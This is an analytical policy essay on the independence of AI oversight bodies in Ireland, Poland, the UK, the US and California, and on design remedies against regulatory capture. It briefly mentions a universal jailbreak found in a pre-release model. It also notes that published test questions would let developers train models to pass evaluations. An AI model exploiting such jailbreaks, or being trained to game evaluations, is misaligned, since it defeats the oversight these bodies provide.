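As of October 2025, Ireland planned to place its AI Office inside the Department of Enterprise. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for an independent body with its own budget and commissioner (Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent*, 2025). The government's draft scheme, published in February 2026, would make the Office a statutory, independent authority, and the council welcomed it (Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body*).

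Ireland's human rights commission warned in May that the scheme risked creating oversight that was "insufficiently independent" and short of resources (IHREC, *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity*, 2026). On June 9 the parliamentary committee on AI called for a standalone agency with its own budget, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The government published its Bill ten days later.

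The committee wanted a standalone agency with a budget independent of the minister. The bill creates the agency, which the February scheme had already promised, but does not give it an independent budget. The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (Oireachtas, 2026) states that the minister will fund the Office from money that parliament votes. The Office also needs the minister's approval, and a second minister's consent, to appoint staff.

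*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, describes the rules on appointments. The board has seven members. After the first board, the minister appoints people recommended by the Public Appointments Service. Ordinary members can serve two consecutive terms, up to eight years in all. The chief executive can serve terms of up to five years each, and ten years in total. A maximum term length gives little protection, since a two-year term would also comply.

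The minister can choose the first board without a recommendation and can also designate the first chief executive. One politician could therefore pick all eight people who will run the Office at the start, when it establishes its practices and hires its staff.

The official descriptions differ on who can dismiss the chief executive. Lynch and Davis write that the board may do so after considering the minister's view. The explanatory memorandum gives the final decision to the minister, who must then send parliament a statement of reasons. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the minister also appoints the board and can remove its members.

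The Bill makes the Office "independent in the performance of its functions" but also requires it to have regard to government policy. On some matters, the minister can direct it in writing to comply with that policy. The minister must show each direction to parliament and cannot use one to influence fines or the Office's coordination of other regulators. This power is still stronger than the one British ministers hold over the Electoral Commission, which only has to consider their statement.

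The Bill also makes a less obvious change to the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can test AI systems before selling them. The February scheme let the Office write the procedures, but the Bill lets the minister make regulations on how to select applicants. A place in the programme is valuable, so the minister could use this power to favour some companies over others, although a published rule is easier to check than a private decision.

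The Office will mostly coordinate, while existing regulators hold the powers to investigate companies and demand data or source code. The minister, Peter Burke, called the Office a "strong, independent institution" in a press release from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026), which is partly fair compared with the other bodies on the sheet.

Two of Ireland's 15 competent authorities under the Act are the ministers for enterprise and transport. As politicians, they cannot be politically independent, and scoring only the new Office would miss this. They can still apply product safety rules fairly, and much of this work is probably routine.

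The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the first appointments on August 5. The Bill allowed the minister to designate these people before the section creating the board took effect, so the appointments alone do not show that the Office had its legal protections by then.

### Poland: the same commission with fewer people of its own

Poland plans to give one new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, all the enforcement powers that Ireland divides among many regulators. The Ministry of Digital Affairs first proposed a fully independent agency, but the finance ministry objected to the cost and argued that the AI Act did not require a new agency.

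interface compares the drafts before and after this dispute:

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who does the daily work?** | A separate bureau | A unit of the Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| **Budget over ten years** | 448 million złoty (€105 million) | 278 million złoty (€65 million) |
| **Planned staff by 2027** | 100 | 70 |

The February draft still guarantees the independence of the commission's chair and members, and of the ministry staff who act for them. An index that covered only the commissioners might therefore show no change. But staff who investigate a company the minister likes would now have careers in that minister's department.

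Cost is a plausible reason for dropping the bureau. It is a weaker explanation for leaving the staff inside the ministry, because the finance ministry had also suggested housing the commission at the telecoms regulator, which it considered cheap too. Cost does not obviously explain a later change either. An earlier draft gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel matters in the unit, but the late February draft gives that authority to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The drafters may have wanted to follow the Civil Service Act, which normally gives directors general this role, but their motive does not change the effect on independence.

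The smaller budget does not make Poland's commission unusually weak, since Spain's AI supervisory agency had about 30 staff in mid-2025, fewer than half of Poland's planned total. The commission also includes representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, so the digital minister would have to influence people from several institutions to control its votes.

The February text had not yet reached parliament, which could restore the bureau or weaken the commission further. Many other countries were no further along. By interface's count, only nine of the EU's 27 members had officially designated their authorities by early 2026.

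### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Their governments set them up in 2023 without founding statutes. Each was called an "AI Safety Institute" until 2025, when its government renamed it and put more emphasis on national security. Neither government needed a vote in the legislature to do this. The changes show how easily a government can redirect a body that exists only by its own decision, though they are not evidence that anyone altered a test result.

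Neither institute can fine a company or stop a release, so a politician who wanted to punish a critic would need another body to act on the institute's findings. In the United States, that body could be the Commerce Department bureau that restricted Anthropic's models in June, since the American center belongs to the same department. The center can advise that bureau but is poorly placed to check it from outside.

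The British institute has shown some willingness to publish findings unfavorable to AI companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of request) and published the result. This is modest evidence of independence from industry. OpenAI could have responded by refusing to share its next model, but a company may also be glad to have a flaw found before its customers find it.

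### California's approved verifiers

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about private AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that developers need to comply with state law.

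The agency belongs to the governor's administration. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the job to a separate AI standards and safety commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but the final text has no such commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final text below a summary that still describes the commission, which is a good reason to score the text of the law rather than a summary.

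Independence from industry is the greater concern here. A verifier can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes one verifier's conclusions can hire another next time. Credit rating agencies had the same weakness when borrowers paid them.

AB 1405's rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit also became weaker as the bill passed through the legislature. Early versions barred auditors from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final law, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. They could therefore start negotiating the day after finishing. The final law still has a broader ban on audits by anyone whose financial or other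 ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

Under SB 813, hiring a verifier is voluntary. Developers have a reason to hire one because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit does not settle the case. Developers will therefore prefer audits that help them in court.

One political advantage of the voluntary design is that the state cannot block a model by leaving its developer without a verifier's approval. It could still pressure verifiers, since it can suspend or end their designation. The law requires the agency to consider, among other things, conduct that "reasonably calls into question" a verifier's integrity or competence. How much protection this gives will depend on the procedures the agency writes.

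Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. OpenAI's support is not evidence of capture, because the laws allow for either credible or lenient audits, and a company may support them because it expects to pass credible audits or because it expects to fail those and wants lenient ones.

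### American proposals

None of the federal proposals below has become law, and most are too vague to score.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan for a new body on July 14, 2026. The industry would pay for a board of independent technical experts to review advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but the review would later be required to release a model in the United States.

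The plan copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning its industry funds and partly runs it under a government agency's supervision. It inspects brokers, writes rules for them and can fine them. Its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

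On the sheet, Hassabis's body would have industry funding but, eventually, guaranteed access to models before release. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the plan does not settle whether developers could refuse access in the meantime, or how much the body would have to keep classified. Counting board seats would not detect conflicts of interest among public members. Nguyen and colleagues note that public members outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but that critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members develop such conflicts.

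The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July. Claims Journal reports that it would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had not decided who would pay or what the tests would cover. With so little decided, its range for political independence would be close to the full scale of 0 to 6, too wide to be informative.

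Sources disagree on whether the new body would answer to the SEC, as Claims Journal reports, or to a Treasury official, as Gadinis writes. A commission is usually harder for a president to control than a single official, because the president may have to replace more than one person. But all the SEC's members have been Republicans since January 2026, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* neither a commissioner nor a Treasury official is likely to have much protection from dismissal.

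The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but that the effort had stalled. An order alone would be a weak basis for such a body, because the next president could revoke it and making companies join or pay would probably take an act of Congress. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which suggests he has little enthusiasm for an independent regulator.

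Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, according to Gadinis. The veto would make the office much stronger than the current American center, but no more independent. If the president could dismiss the office's head at will, the veto would give the president more influence over AI companies.

Gadinis argues that every such plan ends with a federal official who works for the president. That seems right for Thune's office but is too strong for Hassabis's private board. A president could not simply dismiss the board's members, although the government agency above them could still pressure them.

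### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

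This cannot yet be capture in the strict sense, because there is no regulator whose decisions could show a lasting bias. Sacks's charge is more plausible as a warning that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. A company of Anthropic's size can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The waiting period is evidence against the charge, since it would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

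Whether a bill favors the leading companies depends partly on its details. The charge would be weaker if the duties applied only above a high threshold of capability or spending, because few start-ups would have to meet them. It would be much stronger if the leading companies chose the evaluators or wrote the tests.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules, and Sacks, a venture capitalist, may have one too. Sacks also advises a president who would keep more discretion without an independent regulator. These interests don't make either man's argument wrong. Sacks's objection is consistent with his earlier complaint that America was "tying itself in knots" by pushing for government approval of models, so he did not invent it to attack Anthropic's plan.

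### Why there is almost no record in practice

These scores describe formal independence. The usual measures of independence in practice need years of history, which the American center does not have. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after Trump took office. That gives the center a political vulnerability of 100 per cent, but the figure is based on only one change of government. Kelly may have left because of the new administration, or because a new post at a young institute seldom lasts long.

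The European bodies have even less of a record to measure. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, the same month Ireland's Office got its first board. Neither has yet had a change in the leadership that appoints it. An expert rating the Irish Office's independence today would have to base the rating mostly on the text of the Bill.

A body's first few decisions may also be misleading, because a new regulator often starts with easy cases and the politicians who have just created it have little reason to interfere. It faces a harder test when it first threatens a company the government wants to protect, or clears one the government wants to punish.

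California will take longest. The state has until 2028 to write its criteria, and a verifier's first annual report comes at least 12 months after the state approves the verifier. If the state takes until 2028, there won't be two years of reports to compare until 2030.

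## Designing an AI oversight body that resists capture

Most AI oversight bodies are so new that legislators can still fix their weaknesses cheaply. How much effort this deserves depends on how much harm capture does. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful to the public than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it do more harm than good. A regulation is worth having if

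B − K ≥ η

where *B* is its benefit, *K* its cost and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify it. Capture takes away a further amount, *C*, and is strong when *C* exceeds B − K − η. Suppose the imagined AI regulator prevents £100 million of harm a year at a total cost of £30 million, and only needs to break even. Capture is then weak as long as it does less than £70 million of damage.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that observers are too quick to diagnose it. One study they review re-examines a textbook case from 1927, when the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision, though scholars had blamed it on existing stations that wanted less competition.

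If capture is weak, reducing *C* makes more sense than abolishing the regulator. Nobody can reliably estimate *B* or *C* for AI, but the formula still gives a rough standard for judging remedies. A remedy should reduce the damage from capture by more than it adds to the cost of regulation.

### Appointments and careers

A board is harder to capture than a single director, as long as no one person chooses most of its members. Joseph describes South Korea's election commission, where the president appoints three of the nine members, the National Assembly selects three and the chief justice nominates three. Members serve six years, one more than the president. The split offers less protection than it appears to, because the president's party may control the Assembly and the president also nominates the chief justice.

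An AI regulator could have a board of seven, with two members chosen by the government, two by opposition parties and three by a selection panel. Each would serve one seven-year term without reappointment, and one seat would fall vacant every year. A new government could fill only two seats itself, but if it also controlled the panel, it could eventually fill five. The panel's members should therefore come from several institutions, such as the highest court, the national science academy and the public audit office.

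Staggered terms do less to delay capture when one politician fills every vacancy. Most American commissions limit each party to a bare majority of seats, so a new president often needs only one or two vacancies to gain control. According to *Insulating Agencies*, Rachel Barkow's 2010 article in the Texas Law Review, presidents who took over from the other party historically gained a majority within 13 or 14 months, while Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took 20 months on average. Presidents can also replace the chair of many commissions immediately, and the chair usually has a lot of control over staff and the agenda. A board that elects its own chair for a fixed term would prevent presidents from gaining influence this way.

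A supermajority rule can also fail to prevent capture if one coalition has enough seats to meet it alone. Hungary's parliament appoints election commissioners by a two-thirds majority, and Joseph notes that the ruling coalition held two-thirds of the seats when it chose them. Requiring some opposition votes would help, though a government might then sponsor a fake opposition party. If the parties cannot agree, the law could provide for a random draw from the panel's shortlist, as Mexico did in 2023.

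An odd number of seats reduces ties but doesn't prevent them, since illness or a conflict of interest can leave an even number of members voting. If a tie ends the case, as it does at the US Federal Election Commission, the tie benefits the accused. The law could instead let the staff's written recommendation take effect unless a majority votes against it. This would give unelected staff more power and politicians more reason to interfere in hiring them.

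Cooling-off periods are meant to stop officials from favoring companies they hope to work for later. Members of the Federal Reserve's board cannot work for its member banks for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term. Barkow cites experts who blame the revolving door for the failure of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act on widespread trading abuses until New York's attorney general did. This is suggestive, but the SEC may have had other reasons for moving slowly. An AI regulator's rule should cover shares as well as jobs, because an official who used to work for an AI company and still holds its shares can profit from a lenient decision.

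The main drawback of a two-year cooling-off period is that it makes recruitment harder, since few people can test advanced models and two years is a long time to be away from the industry. Better pay would help. Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, earn more than the SEC commissioners who supervise them. A complete ban on hiring from industry would probably backfire by making the regulator more dependent on what the companies tell it.

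### Money that nobody can threaten to withdraw

Parliament could set the regulator's budget for five years at a time and require the treasury to pay each year's share in one sum on a fixed date. Joseph recommends single payments because a government that pays in instalments can use each one as leverage. Canada's electoral agency gets guaranteed funding for the core of its work and an annual vote for extra costs such as temporary staff. The same split would leave parliament some control over an AI regulator without letting it cut off an investigation's funding.

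Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the SEC's budget when the agency pursued strict rules. Letting a regulator send its budget request straight to the legislature does not protect it enough. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could do this, and Barkow reports that it went decades without a budget increase.

A levy on companies avoids the annual vote but can create a different dependence. Two American banking regulators were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, and those institutions could switch between them. Barkow argues that the regulators competed for this business by overriding state consumer protection laws. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, follow a formula in the statute, and go into a fund that the companies do not control. The fund also needs a reserve in case a large payer leaves. For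 the imagined regulator, which gets half of its £30 million budget from one company, a reserve of £30 million would replace that company's payments for two years.

Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of the writing of safety standards and have companies pay for shared testing tools instead. They would also put funding and access to unreleased models in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

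How private auditors are chosen and paid also affects their independence. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes and describes auditors chosen by the audited company as prone to leniency. The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Methods for measuring pollution are also much more settled than methods for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

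Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could do the less sensitive work under public oversight. Public testing would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. Guaranteed funding also protects a lazy or wasteful regulator, so it should depend on regular public audits.

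### Choosing whom to investigate

A regulator has less room for selective enforcement if it cannot choose which models to test. The law could require the same test for every model above a published threshold of capability or computing power. When the test changes, the regulator should also run the new version on comparable models already on the market, so that the next company to launch does not face a harder test than its rivals did. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, a rival's model reportedly had the same flaw, and this rule would have produced the missing comparison between the two.

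Some checks, such as a full inspection of a company's security, take too long to do everywhere. Random selection works well for these. If the regulator draws two of six companies each quarter, and every company is in every draw, the chance that a particular company avoids inspection all year is

(4/6)⁴ ≈ 0.20

Random inspections waste some effort on careful companies, so staff should also be free to inspect where they suspect a problem. They must record which kind each inspection was, because only the random ones give a fair estimate of how often each company breaks the rules.

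The oversight body should also give written reasons when it decides not to act. One line is enough for a trivial complaint, but the leadership should have to explain why it rejected a staff recommendation to investigate. Moss and Carpenter mention a proposal for the White House office that reviews new regulations to review agencies' inaction as well. That could help against industry pressure, but it is a poor safeguard against pressure from the president, because Barkow describes the same office as an effective way for presidents to steer agencies.

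The regulator should not also promote AI companies. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe. Barkow warns that in such agencies short-term economic goals, which are easy to measure, tend to take priority. Poland's planned Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence combines the same two goals in its name.

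### Deadlines and quiet periods

The law must specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on a model. Automatic approval would let a company benefit from answering questions slowly, while automatic refusal would let the regulator block a model by doing nothing. A compromise is to pause the deadline only while the company owes an answer to a written request, and to send any overdue case to the full board for a vote within a week. The board could extend the deadline once, if it published its reasons, because a rushed decision about a dangerous model may be worse than a late one.

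A quiet period would stop the regulator from announcing new accusations or penalties in, say, the 60 days before a national election. US prosecutors already have an informal norm of this kind. The quiet period would make it harder for the regulator to time cases around elections, as some federal prosecutors appear to have done with corruption charges. Routine approvals should continue, since halting them would affect which company reached the market first.

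The emergency exception should require a specific and imminent danger, written reasons, and the agreement of a board member whom the government did not choose. Even then, officials might rush cases out just before the quiet period starts, or withhold news of an ally's serious violation until after the vote. Recording when each case was ready would expose both practices.

Joseph suggests a related safeguard for electoral law, where amendments apply only after the next election. A similar delay could apply to changes to an AI regulator's board or powers, but not to its technical tests, which need frequent updating.

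### A public enforcement log

A regulator could supply the data for most of the comparisons that outsiders currently cannot make. It would open a log entry for every complaint, test, inspection and staff referral, including those that led to no action.

| Field | What the regulator records | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Case number** | One number per investigation, with links to related cases | Whether ten penalties are really one case |
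| **Target** | Company, model and version | Who faces action and who does not |
| **Origin** | Random draw, routine test, complaint or staff suspicion, and who complained | Whether rivals' complaints drive enforcement |
| **Alleged violation** | The rule, and a seriousness score on a published scale | Whether similar violations lead to similar action |
| **Test result** | Test version, score range, safeguards and form of release | Whether two models were alike |
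| **Comparable cases** | The cases staff compared, and the published criteria they used | Whether staff left out an obvious match |
| **Dates** | Complaint, opening, end of staff work, arrival with the leadership, decision, announcement | Where a delay arose |
| **Pauses** | Who requested each one, why, and for how many days | Whether every company got as much time |
| **Staff recommendation** | Proposed action and penalty, with the estimated chance of success in court | Whether leaders pursue weaker cases against some companies |
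| **Outside contacts** | Date, person and subject of each contact with politicians, other agencies or companies | Whether the case changed direction afterwards |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Officials' ties to companies or parties, and who stood aside | Whether officials with ties took part |
| **Decision** | Votes, final penalty, reasons for acting or not acting, and any skipped steps | Whether the reasons fit other cases |
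| **Appeal** | The court's ruling or the settlement | How cases against each group turn out |
| **Withheld information** | Its type, who withheld it, the legal ground and an expiry date | Whether secrecy is unusually common for one company |

Most fields could become public when a case closes, or after a year if it is still open. Staff estimates should stay confidential for another year so that the company cannot use them in settlement talks or an appeal.

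For the imagined regulator, the log would show outsiders that the critic's file spent 12 weeks with the director and that the company had not asked for a pause. If the minister had called in the second week, the log would show that too. None of this would prove a motive, but the director would have to explain the delay.

Officials could still falsify log entries or leave out a phone call. To make later changes detectable, the regulator could publish a digital fingerprint of each entry on the day staff write it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text and a secret random string, and changing even one word would produce a different code. Companies could also file their own records of contacts with the regulator, and an auditor could compare these with the log. The extra paperwork would take staff away from investigations, so routine matters should need only a few fields.

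Delayed release works better than replacing company names with codes, which would hide very little because there are so few developers. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate tiers for public ratings, findings confidential to the company, and classified details of a model's capabilities. They would define the tiers before the first classified finding because national security designations tend to expand. The log would normally show a case's existence and dates on schedule, but the description of a vulnerability would stay secret until the company fixed it. Extending the secrecy would require new written reasons.

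An inspector with a security clearance could read the complete entries, repeat the comparisons and report whether the secret material changes the result. The inspector should work outside the regulator and, in the United States, outside the executive branch, where President Trump dismissed about 17 agency inspectors general in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be safer because the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term.

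### When the president can dismiss the regulator

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term probably gives an American AI regulator little protection. The loss matters, but removal protection was always weaker than it looked. Barkow noted in 2010 that protected officials usually resigned when a president asked, and that those from the president's party generally wanted to follow the president's agenda.

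AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* argues that other safeguards should compensate, and suggests more specific statutes, stronger disclosure and procedural requirements, and rules that nobody can change for a limited period. Congress could, for example, write into law the testing threshold, the deadline and the duty to keep a log, and bar changes to the test procedure for a year. The president could still replace the director, but the new director would have to apply the same procedure to the next company.

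AI can change a lot in a year, so the law would need to allow emergency rule changes that apply to every company and expire after perhaps 90 days. Fixed rules also help less with investigations, where somebody has to judge how serious a violation is.

Separating testing from punishment might preserve some legal protection against removal. A body that only tests models and publishes the results would have none of the powers on which the *Slaughter* ruling relied, but it is uncertain whether the courts would accept that protection.

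In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) doubts that politicians would pass structural reforms like Barkow's. He proposes a body within the executive branch to investigate and document capture, along with procedures that push Congress to act on its recommendations. He also suggests that the executive could be required to carry them out unless Congress formally objected. These procedures deal well with the problem of ignored reports. But the president could now probably dismiss the investigators as easily as the regulators they investigate, so Congress's own auditor again looks like a better choice.

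### States, courts and overlapping regulators

The 50 state attorneys general do not depend on the president for their jobs, and they usually come from both parties. Barkow points out that state enforcement surged in the 1980s, when the federal government favoured deregulation. States later brought fraud cases against mortgage lenders, although federal regulators stopped them from pursuing lenders affiliated with national banks. A federal AI law that set minimum standards and let states go further would keep this check, but companies would face more varied rules, and some attorneys general would sue for publicity.

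State enforcement mainly protects against a federal regulator that does too little. It does not help a company that the federal regulator is already treating unfairly, and neither does adding a second federal regulator. If each of two regulators independently has a 20 per cent chance of being too friendly to a company, the chance that both are is only 4 per cent. But if each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being unfairly hostile, the chance that the company faces at least one hostile regulator is 36 per cent.

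When regulators' responsibilities overlap, each may also wait for the other to act. Barkow would make one of them the primary enforcer and warns against giving an agency under the president's control a veto over an insulated agency.

Courts are better placed to protect a company from unfair treatment, but they are often too slow. The Commerce Department lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it. American courts also rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, following the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Congress could change this for AI by letting affected parties sue when the regulator misses a deadline or gives no reasons.

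### A private standards board

To avoid presidential control, Gadinis proposes that a private board write safety standards for AI and that independent auditors check whether companies follow them. His model is the board that sets international accounting standards. Accounting bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973, and in his view it was little more than a club for about 25 years. It changed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did.

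In 2001 a reform separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members gave up their ties to accounting firms, worked full-time and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained what Gadinis describes as a veto over the board's membership and no other power. Strictly, they approve the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

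No single government could dismiss a private AI board of this kind or rewrite its standards to punish a critic, but the board could still come under political pressure. In October 2008, the International Accounting Standards Board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets in a way that could spare them from reporting losses. European governments had pressed for the change, and the threat that Europe would stop using part of the standards was enough to secure it without anyone being dismissed.

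Accounting also had an established practice to standardise, but Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science for assessing advanced AI. They recommend certifying companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a single day, and saying openly that early evaluations are provisional.

The biggest gap is enforcement, because a standards board can define a violation but somebody else has to decide which company to investigate and when. If that person is a federal official whom the president can dismiss, enforcement can still be selective even when the standard is excellent. The public log would therefore still be needed alongside a private board. The board would also need an authority willing to refuse, as the SEC did, to recognise standards from a board that the companies control.

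### Objections to insulation

Insulated regulators do escape voters' control to some extent. Their defenders usually reply that they do better work, and some evidence supports this. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* compares competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, using the Global Competition Review's quality ratings, which are based on expert opinion and other data. Authorities with more formal independence did better work. Larger staffs and wider powers also improved quality, but formal duties to explain themselves to politicians did not.

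These results suggest that political independence need not make a regulator careless, but the experts who gave the ratings may simply prefer independent authorities. Even if a regulator does good technical work, elected politicians should decide how much risk a country accepts from AI. They can set the general thresholds in public and amend them later without choosing which company gets investigated.

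Boards balanced between parties can deadlock, and a default rule for ties only partly solves this. But one-party boards risk becoming more extreme, because like-minded groups tend to reach more extreme positions than their members held at the start, according to research Barkow cites. A member from the other party can also publish a dissent, which works as a "fire alarm" for legislators and journalists. A dissent helps less when both parties want the same favour for the same company.

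The objection that experts lean towards industry is harder to answer, because they may do so sincerely. Moss and Carpenter discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's worldview and believe they are serving the public. A cooling-off period would not prevent this. The remedies they list include appointing devil's advocates inside the agency and using experts from more varied backgrounds. They also caution that a regulator in a complex field may favour industry simply because it needs the companies' information, and that this may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

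Barkow considers giving the public its own advocate within the agency. The Federal Reserve's experience shows how this can fail. Some of its directors are supposed to represent the public, but banks elect some of them, and most have other demanding jobs. An AI regulator's public advocate would need to work full-time, with a proper staff, and companies should have no part in appointing the advocate.

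*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to sue as the regulator. Companies could try to capture these groups too, so the book recommends letting rival groups compete for the role. With AI, the group's representatives would need security clearances to see some of the material, which would limit who could serve and give the government a say in choosing them.

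Publishing the exact test questions could help companies evade the rules, since a developer could train a model to pass them. The regulator can publish what it tests for and what score triggers action while keeping the questions secret, drawing them from a large pool and releasing old ones after it stops using them. Random inspections stay unpredictable even when everybody knows how the draw works. Secrecy could also help a company evade the rules if it gets a preview of them, as some companies reportedly did of the American review framework.
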